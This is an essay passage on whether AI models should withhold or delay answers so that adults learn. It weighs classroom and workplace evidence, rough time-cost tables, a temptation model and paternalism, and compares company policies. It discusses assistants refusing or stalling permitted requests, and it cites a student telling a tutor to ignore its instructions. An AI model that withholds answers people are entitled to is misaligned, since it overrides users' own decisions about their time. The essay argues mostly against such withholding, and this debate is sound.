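Neither definition identifies what a person wants. When people use Claude for coursework, it produces a document or report in 21% of conversations and an explanation in 20%. A student who has Claude write the whole report is doing coursework but may be avoiding the learning. Explanations are also the main product of 25% of personal conversations, and some of those people may just want to settle an argument. Anthropic writes that "What an output is doesn't tell you what it's for". The model that sorted the ChatGPT messages was given each message and up to ten earlier ones, but not the user's age or job, so it would have had to give the girl and the manager the same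 label.

### Productive Failure with adults

Adults can learn from Productive Failure. Many of the students in the university experiments were adults, and *DIY productive failure* (Chowrira, Smith and colleagues, 2019) reports a trial in an ordinary first-year biology course, where 295 students used the method for two topics and 279 others had the course's usual active learning. But these were students taking a course, and only a handful of studies come closer to working life, mostly in the health professions.

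The largest study is *Measuring the impact of productive failure on nursing students' learning* (2021), which randomly assigned 344 second-year nursing students at an Australian university to Productive Failure or to instruction first. The students treated a manikin representing a child with a closed head injury, discussed what had happened, then went through a second simulation. Among the 331 students whose results were analysed, the Productive Failure group improved more at explaining the condition and at solving new clinical problems (p < 0.001 for both). The difference in factual knowledge could have been due to chance.

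That is a good result in a setting far from school mathematics, but the p-values don't measure how much the students gained. With this many people, a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations would be enough to produce them. The test also came immediately after the simulation, so it doesn't show how they would treat a real child months later.

Two smaller experiments used a problem about how fast a patient's kidneys clear creatinine, a waste product, from the blood. Pharmacists often need to know this rate because many drugs leave the body the same way, but measuring it directly means collecting urine for 24 hours. *Adaptive Expertise in Undergraduate Pharmacy Education* describes how students had to find a way to predict the rate without a urine sample, using information about 534 hospital patients.

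The standard solution for men is to subtract the patient's age from 140, multiply by his weight in kilograms, and divide by 72 times the creatinine level in his blood. For a 72-kilogram man of 60 with a level of 1, the result is 80 millilitres a minute. For a man of 80 with the same weight and level, it is 60. A student who invented a formula from the blood test alone would conclude that both men's kidneys work equally well, an error that a teacher can use, as with the strikers.

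In the first experiment, 40 first-year students at the University of Toronto either tried this problem before instruction or had the instruction first. The groups learned and applied the concept about equally well, but those who tried the problem first were better at learning new, related material afterwards. With 20 people in each group, the experiment could have missed anything short of a very large difference on the other tests. In the second experiment, 42 students either tried the problem or compared other students' wrong solutions with the standard formula. Those who tried it themselves again learned the later material better, straight away and after a week. But German pupils who watched someone else fail did as well as those who failed themselves, so it remains unsettled whether students need to do the failing themselves.

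There is even less evidence about people already doing the job. *Adaptive Expertise in Undergraduate Pharmacy Education* mentions research by Lynch, Orsino and Kawamura on how doctors training in developmental paediatrics learn to handle difficult conversations. In Singapore, the Institute for Adult Learning (IAL) had eight adult educators try the method in 2022 and 2023. IAL's *Leveraging Productive Failure to Deepen Adult Teaching and Learning* (2024) describes a class of 12 healthcare professionals who role-played coaching colleagues, including a defensive one who was doing his job badly, before learning a coaching framework. The project team reports good results from interviews, surveys and observation, but mentions no comparison group.

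One of the Singapore educators recalled that several learners were frustrated that nobody had taught them the steps and had to be convinced to trust the process. Unlike these learners, who had come to a class, the manager has only opened a chat window, and an assistant would have to persuade him too.

The Toronto students had also agreed to give up their time. They received $30 for a two-hour session, according to ICE Blog, a medical education blog of the Royal College of Physicians and Surgeons of Canada. No patient was waiting during the session, and a half-finished formula did no harm. As in a school lesson, the students had a well-chosen problem and instruction afterwards.

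Researchers in the classroom studies used a final test to find out whether struggling first had helped students learn. A company that delays its assistant's answers usually has no such test. It would also lose some users, who can easily switch to another assistant and get the answer without attempting the problem, so the delay would affect only people willing to put up with it.

### Five people who ask for help

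Suppose a shop's payment page breaks in the afternoon and has to work again by six o'clock. A junior programmer pastes the error message into an AI assistant. If the assistant delays giving him a fix, he could miss the deadline while customers can't pay, but he could also learn to trace a fault to its cause, which Trifonov and Levit consider the important part of this kind of work. If the assistant gives him a patch, it can restore the service and still leave him unable to explain the failure, reject a tempting but unsafe fix, or recover from a similar failure next month.

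He does need that skill without AI if his job is to take over when the assistant gets it wrong. The Decoder's *Just ten minutes of using AI as an answer machine* reports that in Shen and Tamkin's experiment, 52 developers, mostly juniors like him, learned a new programming skill, and those with AI learned less. But the payment page can't wait, so he could take the fix now and spend an hour the next morning on a similar fault in a test copy, without help. INSEAD Knowledge warns about junior staff who habitually defer to AI on hard cases, which is different from accepting one fix under a deadline. If a company's juniors have a deadline every day, it has a training problem that a slower assistant wouldn't solve and would make more expensive.

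A senior programmer might paste in the same message as a junior one. She has traced dozens of faults like this, so having to think for five minutes before getting an answer would teach her almost nothing, and her time costs more. She needs the skill even more than he does, because he will call her when the assistant fails. Her risk is losing it through lack of use, as may have happened to the doctors in the Polish colonoscopy study. Working through a hard fault alone now and then would give her practice, but being held up on every routine one would mostly annoy her.

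A man who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, has a headache and asks an assistant whether he can take ibuprofen. He shouldn't without medical advice, because the two together raise the risk of serious bleeding. If the assistant asked him to guess first, he might guess that it was fine and close the app. Guessing might help him remember the answer, but he couldn't work it out by reasoning about headaches, and he doesn't need to be able to predict drug interactions himself. He needs a correct answer, which a pharmacist can check. A pharmacy student, who does need to learn to predict interactions, might ask the same question while studying for an exam.

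A *user with a disability* may ask for help with a task that practice can't teach them to do unaided. For example, a blind analyst might ask an assistant to read out a chart of two suppliers' delivery times, which a sighted colleague can read at a glance. Making her attempt something first wouldn't teach her to see the chart, and it would put back, perhaps thirty times a day, the barrier that the assistant had removed.

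She may still want to learn how to measure consistency. If so, the assistant should read out the figures at once, but it could let her try a formula of her own before explaining standard deviation. Trifonov and Levit make a similar distinction for tests, which can remove help with the reasoning without removing accommodations. But an assistant can't always tell which kind of help it is giving. A request to tidy up a paragraph may come from a dyslexic engineer or from a student on a writing course, and the engineer shouldn't have to disclose a disability to get a prompt reply.

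The retiree learning a language is the easiest case. She asks how to say "my grandson has grown" in Portuguese, and a minute's delay does no harm. Trying first could show her that she knows the word for "grandson" but not the past tense. The evidence comes mostly from the memory experiments with word pairs, so it supports a short attempt followed by the answer. She doesn't strictly need the skill, since a phone can translate for her, but she wants to talk to her grandson without one. If she broke a tooth on holiday in Lisbon, she would want the translation immediately.

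These cases show that how much a skill matters to someone is a poor guide to whether a delay will help. The senior programmer needs her skill most and would gain the least from a compulsory attempt, while the retiree could do without hers and might gain the most. A delay is most useful to someone who wants to learn, doesn't yet know the material, and has the time. Premise 4 is true of adults in that position but false of many others, and it may stop being true of the same person an hour later.

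### What five compulsory minutes would cost

Delaying answers also takes time from people who aren't trying to learn. As a rough calculation, suppose an assistant makes people try for five minutes before it answers, and 10 of every 100 requests are for learning. People then spend 500 minutes trying, and 450 of those minutes go to requests where they gain little. For the delay to break even, each learning request has to produce a benefit worth 50 minutes of somebody's time.

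The result depends heavily on what share of users are learners and how well the assistant can guess which ones are. In the table, an assistant that is "90% right" delays its answers to 90% of learning requests and wrongly delays its answers to 10% of the rest.

| Learning requests in 100 | Who has to wait | Minutes spent by learners | Minutes spent by others | Benefit needed per learner delayed |
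|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Everyone | 50 | 450 | 50 minutes |
| 30 | Everyone | 150 | 350 | 17 minutes |
| 10 | Assistant's guess, 80% right | 40 | 90 | 16 minutes |
| 10 | Assistant's guess, 90% right | 45 | 45 | 10 minutes |
| 30 | Assistant's guess, 90% right | 135 | 35 | 6 minutes |

Guessing which users want to learn helps, but less than one might expect. In the fourth row, even though the assistant guesses correctly 90% of the time, half of the people it delays aren't there to learn, because those users far outnumber the learners. Asking users whether they want to try first would take less time. If each person took three seconds to answer, the total would be five minutes over the 100 requests.

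Whether a benefit of 50 minutes is realistic depends on the skill. If learning to calculate a standard deviation saved the manager two minutes a month, he would need just over two years to make up 50 minutes. If learning to trace a common fault saved the junior programmer an hour a month, he would make it up in the first month.

However, a compulsory attempt won't always determine whether someone learns something. In Giebl's programming experiment, trying before searching raised test scores by 6 percentage points. Suppose, very roughly, that 6 in 100 learners learn a skill only because they attempted it first. Then the skill has to be worth about 14 hours to justify delaying everyone, but only 83 minutes if the assistant delays only learners. Plenty of skills are worth that much, but far fewer of the things people ask a chatbot about are worth 14 hours.

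These figures omit some effects that count for and against the rule. People who came for a quick answer may occasionally catch an error because they thought first. Others will type nonsense to get past the delay, or leave, so they avoid spending the five minutes but learn nothing. Some learners will have tried before they asked, so the compulsory attempt will be their second. These effects are unlikely to justify a five-minute rule for everyone when only a tenth of requests are for learning.

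### Adults have skills to lose

A defender of withholding could reply that this calculation gives too much weight to people's immediate goals. The manager wants his answer today, but he may also want to be a competent manager in ten years, and no single request is important enough to make him consider that. Liu and colleagues, whose participants were all adults, contrast AI systems with mentors, who also care about how the other person develops, and a good mentor does sometimes refuse to answer.

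This is the best argument for extending the classroom findings to adults, and some evidence fits it. The chess players used the help button more over time, and in the logic puzzles that Wu and colleagues gave to adults, heavy users of AI ended up doing worse than comparable people without it. But light users did about as well as similar people who had no AI, which suggests that an occasional answer does little harm.

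Adults' own reports are more positive. In Anthropic's survey of about 9,700 regular Claude users, 68% said they were learning more with AI, and people who handed over whole tasks said so about as often as everyone else. Anthropic notes that these are self-assessments and don't rule out a loss of skill. People in the puzzle experiments misjudged how AI had affected their abilities, so the survey is weak evidence of how much adults learn.

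So adults do have something to lose, and they may not notice losing it. That doesn't mean an assistant should withhold answers from them in general. A delay on 100 requests takes more than eight hours of the senior programmer's time, spread over faults she mostly understands. She could instead spend two of those hours working on one hard problem without AI, chosen to exercise the skill. Her employer could schedule this practice, as hospitals and airlines schedule drills, and check afterwards whether it had worked.

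The argument also applies to society as a whole. Instant answers could leave each person better off, yet everyone may suffer if too few people can tell when AI is wrong or take over when it fails. Trifonov and Levit trace this worry to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of automation", which points out that automation can leave people responsible for rare failures while taking away the routine work that taught them how to handle those failures.

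Trifonov and Levit extend this to whole professions. They treat expertise as a stock that grows with practice and shrinks as people stop practising or leave. Letting AI do a junior's work can make sense for an individual firm, especially if it expects to hire seniors trained elsewhere. They call this a hypothesis and don't claim they can measure the stock yet. They cite an observational study by Hao and colleagues (2026), which found that AI use in science was associated with higher output per scientist and smaller teams with fewer junior researchers. Trifonov and Levit note that this doesn't show that anyone has become less skilled.

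If the hypothesis is right, society needs enough people who can do the work, spread widely enough to challenge an AI system, repair what it breaks and teach others, but not every user has to be one of them. The remedy would be to fund real practice for trainee programmers, nurses and auditors, since slowing down the man with the headache would not produce more people with these skills.

### Which skills are worth keeping

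The main reason for keeping a skill is usually that people need to check AI's work, but this reason gets weaker in some fields as AI improves. Someone who is right less often than the system will tend to make its decisions worse by overruling it, unless they can tell which of its answers are doubtful. Software can also do some of the checking. A proof checker can confirm every step of a mathematical proof, so nobody has to stay good at long derivations for that purpose, but someone still has to understand the theorem well enough to tell whether it is the one they wanted proved.

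The case for withholding answers is stronger for skills that people need when help is missing or comes too late. A nurse whose young patient with a head injury suddenly gets worse may have to act before she can type a question. Better AI would only partly weaken this argument, because it depends on how quickly things can go wrong and how often systems fail. The argument also applies only to the few people who will handle such emergencies, so it is a reason to train nurses but doesn't support delaying answers for all users.

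It is harder to predict whether people will still need the judgement to decide what to ask for and whether an answer suits the situation. When Anthropic asked survey respondents what AI would never be able to do at work, they most often mentioned judgement and knowledge of context, and experienced people were especially likely to do so. Yet over a third of respondents expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year. They can't all be right about how long human judgement will remain better than AI's. If a skill takes ten years to build and nobody knows whether it will be needed, it is sensible to keep some people in practice in case it is, provided that this doesn't take too many resources.

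Other skills are worth keeping because people enjoy having them. Chess programs have been better than any human for decades, but over 200 club players still signed up for 12 weeks of training. The retiree's Portuguese is another example. Better AI doesn't weaken this reason, but people should choose for themselves which skills to keep for enjoyment.

Most adults don't need to learn much of the rest. The manager will probably never need to square and add up distances by hand. He does need to know that two suppliers with the same average can differ in reliability, and that a smaller standard deviation means a more consistent supplier. He would then know enough to object if his assistant reported standard deviations of 1 and 3 but recommended the second supplier as the more consistent. He could learn this from a clear answer in about a minute.

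## Who should decide that an answer is held back

Suppose the manager's assistant won't give him even that one-minute answer until he has tried to invent a measure of his own, because its maker thinks the effort will do him good. Even if the maker is right about the benefit, it may not be entitled to make him do it. Premise 5 is that the assistant, or the company behind it, is entitled to impose the delay.

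*Paternalism* means interfering with someone's choice, without their consent, for their own good. A company that slows its answers to save on computing provides poor service, but it isn't paternalistic, because it isn't acting for the user's good. A student who turns on a mode that makes her try first has consented. A mathematics app that advertises hints and no solutions doesn't interfere with anyone's choice, since people who want solutions can use something else. A general assistant is the difficult case, because people open it expecting an answer.

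No company has to sell answers, just as no bookshop has to stock every book, so a company can probably make its assistant as unhelpful as it likes. But the manager would still have a fair complaint if he had paid for an assistant and got a tutor. His complaint would be stronger if every assistant withheld answers, because then he couldn't go elsewhere.

### The case against making adults wait

The manager knows when he has to choose a supplier, what he has already tried and whether he will face the same choice again, so his request for the answer is good evidence of what he needs. It is also a decision about his own time, and he is entitled to make it even if he decides badly. If an assistant could predict his needs better than he can, his request would be weaker evidence of them, but he would still be entitled to decide how to use his time.

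In *On Liberty*, even John Stuart Mill wrote that we may seize someone who is about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. An assistant nearly always has time to give a warning, so it can tell the manager that he will probably remember more if he tries first, and then let him decide.

A general delay is also unfair to people who judged their own needs correctly. The senior programmer, who asks for a fix because she doesn't need the practice, would have to wait so that somebody else might learn. We accept seat belt laws, which also inconvenience careful drivers, because fastening a belt takes a second and can save a life. A compulsory five-minute wait is a much greater inconvenience and, as the earlier calculation showed, falls mostly on people who didn't come to learn.

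### People who know they ask too much

Imposing a delay is easiest to justify when people disapprove of their own requests. The chess players knew that the help button was bad for their game, yet they pressed it more and more often. An assistant that held back the best move would have helped them do what they had signed up to do.

Liu and colleagues suggest how such a habit could grow. After an AI has finished several tasks in seconds, people may come to expect that speed, so working alone feels slower and harder than it used to. They are then more tempted to ask the AI again, which shifts their expectations further. Liu and colleagues also suggest that people who rarely work alone never find out what they can do. The experiments lasted about a quarter of an hour, so they couldn't show whether either process builds up over months. If the first one does, a person's requests partly reflect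 the quick answers they got earlier, and are weaker evidence of what they want.

### How an unused option can make someone worse off

*Taking the Easy Way Out* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2026) proposes a model in which ignoring a tempting option takes effort, so an extra option can hurt. Economists usually assume it can't, because anyone who doesn't want the option can ignore it.

A junior researcher repeatedly chooses between a quick project, which yields 1 immediately if it succeeds, and a long one, which yields more but only in the next period. She can do the work herself or give it to an AI. While she is unskilled, the AI succeeds more often than she does, but she stays unskilled if she uses it. If she works alone, she can become skilled, and from then on she always succeeds.

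Turning down an immediate reward takes effort equal to α × (best immediate reward available − immediate reward chosen)², where α measures how hard she finds it to resist temptation. Because of the square, giving up twice as much takes four times the effort.

As a made-up example, suppose she succeeds 50% of the time alone and 80% of the time with AI, a successful long project is worth 2.5 to her today, and α is 2. Doing the long project alone is worth 1.25 on average (half of 2.5), before subtracting the cost of resisting the quick reward. Without AI, the quick reward is worth 0.5 on average, so resisting it costs 2 × 0.5² = 0.5 and leaves her with 0.75. With AI available, the quick reward is worth 0.8 on average, so resisting it costs 2 × 0.8² = 1.28 and leaves her with −0.03.

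| What the unskilled researcher does | Value if there is no AI | Value if AI is available |
|---|---|---|
| Quick project, alone | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Long project, alone | 0.75 | −0.03 |
| Quick project, with AI | – | 0.80 |
| Long project, with AI | – | 0.72 |

Once she is skilled, her best choice is the quick project, which gives her 1 in every period.

If she is patient, she will turn down the AI so that she can become skilled. Without AI, she would have done the long project, worth 0.75. With AI available, the long project is too hard to stick to, so she does the quick one alone, worth 0.32. Having AI available reduces the value she gets from that period by more than half, even though she never uses it. Fudenberg and Levine call this change of project *reversal*.

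Suppose she is less patient and cares as much about this period as about all later ones together. She gives the quick project to the AI and gets 0.80 in every period, but never becomes skilled. Without AI she would have had 0.75 at first and 1 afterwards, an average of 0.875 with her weights. Fudenberg and Levine call this *discouragement*. Someone less troubled by temptation might keep the long project but have the AI do it, which also leaves her unskilled. They call this *blowing off*.

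AI can also lead someone to acquire a skill she would otherwise have avoided. In the model, skill brings temptation because a skilled person is certain to succeed at the quick project. When the value of the long project is raised to 4 and α to 3.6, an unskilled researcher without AI gets 1.1 in each period from long projects. If she became skilled, resisting the quick project would reduce her payoff by 3.6 instead of 0.9. She would give in and get 1, so she prefers to stay unskilled.

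AI removes this advantage of being unskilled because it offers her a large immediate reward anyway. She can now get at most about 0.9 without becoming skilled. If she is patient enough, she learns and gets 1, down from the 1.1 she had before. Fudenberg and Levine call this *encouragement* and point out that it leaves her worse off. So even if a company could show that its users had become more skilled, that wouldn't prove it had made them better off.

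All of this is theory, without data. The model assumes that AI does the whole task, so it makes no distinction between a tutor and an AI that just gives answers. It also assumes that skilled people do better alone than with AI, which is true of fewer tasks as AI improves. The reversal depends on the cost of resisting the AI being squared. If that cost were only α times the reward given up, an unused AI would still make the person worse off, but she wouldn't change projects.

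The main assumption is that having an assistant available but not using it is a burden. This is plausible for someone trying to write with a chatbot open in the next tab. The few people in the fraction experiment who did not use the assistant did well afterwards, but they may be people who find it easy to resist.

Even if the model is right, it doesn't justify a delay for everyone. The researcher who averages 0.80 with AI would average 0.875 without it. Someone with the same projects and patience but no trouble resisting temptation (α = 0) averages 2 with AI and would average 1.875 without it, so a ban would help the researcher and harm the other person. Under the model, a delay would also probably achieve little if users could skip it with a button or get an answer at once from another company's assistant, because the immediate reward would still be easy to get.

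Fudenberg and Levine conclude that there may be a role for training rules and staged access, in which people get AI after they have built the skill. An employer or a school can arrange this more easily than an assistant that answers a researcher's questions one at a time.

### Binding oneself in advance

The struggling researcher in the model would be glad to have the AI taken away, as long as it happened before she was tempted to use it. People can restrict their own later choices in this way with a *commitment device*, such as a savings account that charges for early withdrawals or a program that blocks certain websites until the evening.

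An assistant could offer something similar. On Sunday, the junior programmer might tell it not to fix any faults in his practice project until he has written down what he thinks is wrong, and to wait a day before accepting a change to this rule. On Wednesday he gets stuck and demands the fix. The assistant refuses on the terms he chose and agreed to, even though this looks like paternalism.

However, the rule he set on Sunday shouldn't always hold. By Wednesday he may know something new, such as that the fault in his practice project has also taken down the shop's payment page. He therefore needs a way to lift the rule that is too slow for a moment of weakness but quick enough for an emergency. For example, he could name a colleague who can lift it. Limiting the rule to one project also helps, because he can still ask about everything else.

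Commitment devices suit the chess players well, since many of those who had the button said they would rather train without tips, though fewer might have signed up for a lock. They don't help people who don't realise they have a problem, such as the Turkish students who used the ordinary chatbot and thought they had learned as much as everyone else. The programmer can still open another assistant on his phone, but he would have to deliberately break his own rule, which may be enough to stop him on some days.

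### What the companies have built and written

In 2025 OpenAI added study mode to ChatGPT, Anthropic introduced a learning mode for Claude, and Google added Guided Learning to Gemini. All three guide people towards an answer with questions and smaller steps. Users choose these modes, so they raise no problem of consent, but a student can go back to the ordinary assistant when the work gets hard. The trials of hint-giving tutors, like the one in Turkey, tested researchers' own designs, so they didn't measure how well these products work. To judge the products, we would need to know how many people turn these modes on, how many leave halfway through a problem, and how those who stay do later without AI.

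The companies also publish documents about how their ordinary assistants should behave. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the character and values that Anthropic wants Claude to have. They ask Claude to care about people's long-term wellbeing without being paternalistic, and not to encourage reliance that isn't in a person's interest. They consider reliance acceptable if the person "would endorse on reflection" relying on Claude in that way. For example, a user who needs some code may not want to learn how to write it, so Claude should just provide it unless the user has said that they want to improve or Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it is bad for them.

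This test gives sensible results for most of the people in this debate. The manager would endorse relying on an assistant for standard deviations. The chess players wouldn't endorse their use of the button, so the test counts against helping them even though they asked for help. But the request "show me the best move" looks the same whether or not the player would endorse it on reflection, so an assistant can't apply the test unless it has been told about the training goal.

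Askell and colleagues treat trust in AI as a separate matter. They compare it to relying on a good doctor or an encyclopedia, which is healthy if the source is reliable and people would notice if it stopped being reliable. That standard addresses overreliance, but someone could meet it and still lose the skills that the assistant replaces.

OpenAI's equivalent document is its *Model Spec* (2025). In one example from the 27 October 2025 version, a developer has set up a mathematics tutor for a ninth-grader and told it to give hints but no solutions. The student has to find the sides of a garden that covers 40 square metres and is 3 metres longer than it is wide, and tells the tutor to ignore its instructions and solve the problem. OpenAI wants the model to keep guiding the student, starting with how to turn the description into an equation.

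The model refuses there because the developer's instructions outrank the student's, so the refusal doesn't depend on the model's judgment of what is good for the student. Without such instructions, OpenAI's defaults favour answering. Models should prefer "producing an immediately usable artifact", such as a finished email, to a partial one that leaves the user with more work. They may politely object to what seems to be against a user's interests, but should respect the user's final decision. They should also keep long-term goals in mind without pursuing goals that nobody gave them. Under these defaults, an assistant may offer the manager a lesson but not insist on one.

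OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list two later revisions. The December 2025 revision added principles for users under 18. The 18 August 2026 revision dealt with relationships between assistants and teenagers, questions that rest on false premises, and being clear about what a model can do. None of the listed changes concerns tutoring or reliance on answers, though OpenAI also made small edits that it didn't describe.

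OpenAI is stricter about emotional reliance. In October 2025 it added a section that discourages behaviour likely to isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on an assistant. This section has the highest level of authority, so neither developers nor users can override it. The preference for finished work is only a guideline, so a student can change it by making clear that she wants to learn.

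These documents describe what the companies want, and models don't always comply. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.4 Thinking had an overall compliance rate of 87%, and the older GPT-4o had 72%. Those rates cover the whole *Model Spec*, so compliance in tutoring could be higher or lower.

### Whether an assistant can know what is good for someone

Liu and colleagues want companies to build assistants that support people's long-term competence and hold back help when a good mentor would. They think that tutors which only ask questions, or limits on how long people use AI, "might help at the margins" but will be "band-aids", because people will still be tempted to hand over their work.

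The example given is a student who keeps asking a mentor to solve coding problems. Eventually the mentor realises that the student isn't learning to code, sits them down and talks about why practice matters. The mentor has advantages that most assistants lack. The student came to learn, and the mentor has watched the same person ask repeatedly. The mentor also starts a conversation, so the student can explain that their plans have changed and they only need the program to run.

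A natural objection to letting the assistant decide is that it can't know what is good for someone in the long run. To judge whether the manager should learn to measure consistency, it would have to predict his career, the reliability of future AI, and what else he would do with the time. A longer memory of his requests would help with some of this, but he may not want a company to keep a record of everything he can't do. Part of the question has no factual answer, because people differ in how much they value being able to do arithmetic unaided.

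I find this objection convincing against an assistant that decides for people, but much weaker against one that asks them. When the manager asks for a standard deviation a third time, the assistant could give him the figures and offer to show him how to calculate them himself next time. To do this, it only needs to notice that he has asked repeatedly. If he says no, it can stop offering.

The call for restraint also goes beyond what Liu and colleagues tested. They did not compare their assistant with one designed to protect people's competence, and they acknowledge that they don't know whether a tutor that asks questions would avoid the harm they found.

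### Schools and employers

A school can answer many of the questions that an assistant can't. It knows that the girl starts standard deviation tomorrow, that a teacher will explain it, and that a test will follow. We also expect schools to make some decisions for children, so the objection to paternalism is weaker there.

Some American school systems have heavily restricted AI use. New York City has sharply limited it from kindergarten to eighth grade, and the Los Angeles school district has in effect barred students from using chatbots, according to a Korean news report based on the *New York Times* (정, 2026, *AI 쓰다 스스로 생각 안 해"⋯MIT, '인지적 항복' 경고*). The report is brief and second-hand, so the rules may contain exceptions it doesn't mention.

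Universities, whose students are mostly adults, disagree about whether to restrict AI. 정 reports that the University of Chicago has banned AI in some required courses, and that Berkeley's law school forbids students to use it for planning or drafting graded work. Harvard is expanding teaching that uses AI. A committee at MIT warned that students who turn to AI at the first difficulty may only think they have learned, but it did not recommend a ban. These differences have caused confusion, and some universities leave the rules to each professor.

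An adult law student can reasonably accept such a rule. She enrolled to become a lawyer, the rule covers only her coursework, and her degree is worth more if employers can trust that graduates can draft. But a rule about school or coursework is hard to enforce at home, where the pupils in the Chinese study copied their homework. Schools may have to move some of the important work into the classroom.

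Employers have a weaker claim than schools to decide that answers are held back, but a stronger one than AI companies. The firm that runs the shop's website can tell its juniors to trace one fault a week without AI, because it pays for their time and depends on their skill. It should apply that rule only to people who need the practice. A firm that limited every programmer's assistant to hints would repeat the mistake of the general delay, and its staff would find the limit harder to escape because changing jobs is harder than changing chatbots.

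### Five policies compared

Each policy below gives the decision to somebody different. The last two columns show what would probably happen to the manager, who just wants to choose a supplier, and to a chess player who knows he overuses help.

| Policy | Who decides | The manager | The chess player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | The user, at every request | Gets his answer | Keeps asking |
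| Learning mode that users turn on | The user, in advance | Gets his answer | Gets help until he turns it off |
| Delay by default, with an override | The company, then the user | Skips the delay every time | Probably skips it too |
| Delay inferred from context | The assistant | Usually gets his answer | Has to wait if the assistant recognises training |
| Control by a school or employer | The institution | Depends on his firm | Has to wait if his coach says so |

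*Always answering* is bad for people whose requests work against their own aims, including pupils who copy answers, many of whom would say if asked that they want to pass their exams. Its advantage is that it never obstructs people who are right about what they need.

A *learning mode* will probably fail because people don't use it. Most of the students in Giebl's study usually searched for the answer straight away, although over half thought it was better to guess first. People who do turn the mode on may leave it at the first difficult step. Half the students did this in a study cited by Hou and colleagues, when they could switch off a tutor's restrictions. Making the mode slow to exit, as the junior programmer did, would help with this, as long as users choose that setting themselves.

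A default delay that users can override leaves the final decision to them. But people who see the same obstacle every day learn to click through it, so the delay soon becomes a minor nuisance to everyone and teaches hardly anyone. If the company makes the override harder to find, people will be more inclined to switch to another assistant. Asking users once whether they want to learn a topic, and remembering the reply, would interrupt them less and give the assistant more information about what they want.

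A *delay inferred from context* could work better than any of these if the assistant guessed well. But wrong guesses may repeatedly delay answers for the same people, such as an adult who writes like a teenager or an engineer whose dyslexia makes his requests look like a student's. People would also learn to claim that they were teachers or had a deadline. An assistant that delays an answer on this basis should at least tell the user so and explain how to end the delay. Otherwise the manager might conclude that the assistant doesn't know the answer.

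*Control by an institution* is limited because people can use another tool at home. Institutions can also restrict AI for bad reasons, such as wanting to look strict, or keep a rule long after the skill it was meant to protect has stopped mattering. But of the five policies, only this one allows whoever imposes the delay to also be responsible for the teaching that follows and to test whether anyone learned.

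Premise 5 is therefore mostly false for a company that makes a general assistant for adults. The company may offer to hold answers back, and it may enforce a restriction that a user has chosen or a school has set for its pupils. If the company wants the manager to learn about standard deviation, its assistant can give him the answer and ask whether he would like to try the next problem himself.
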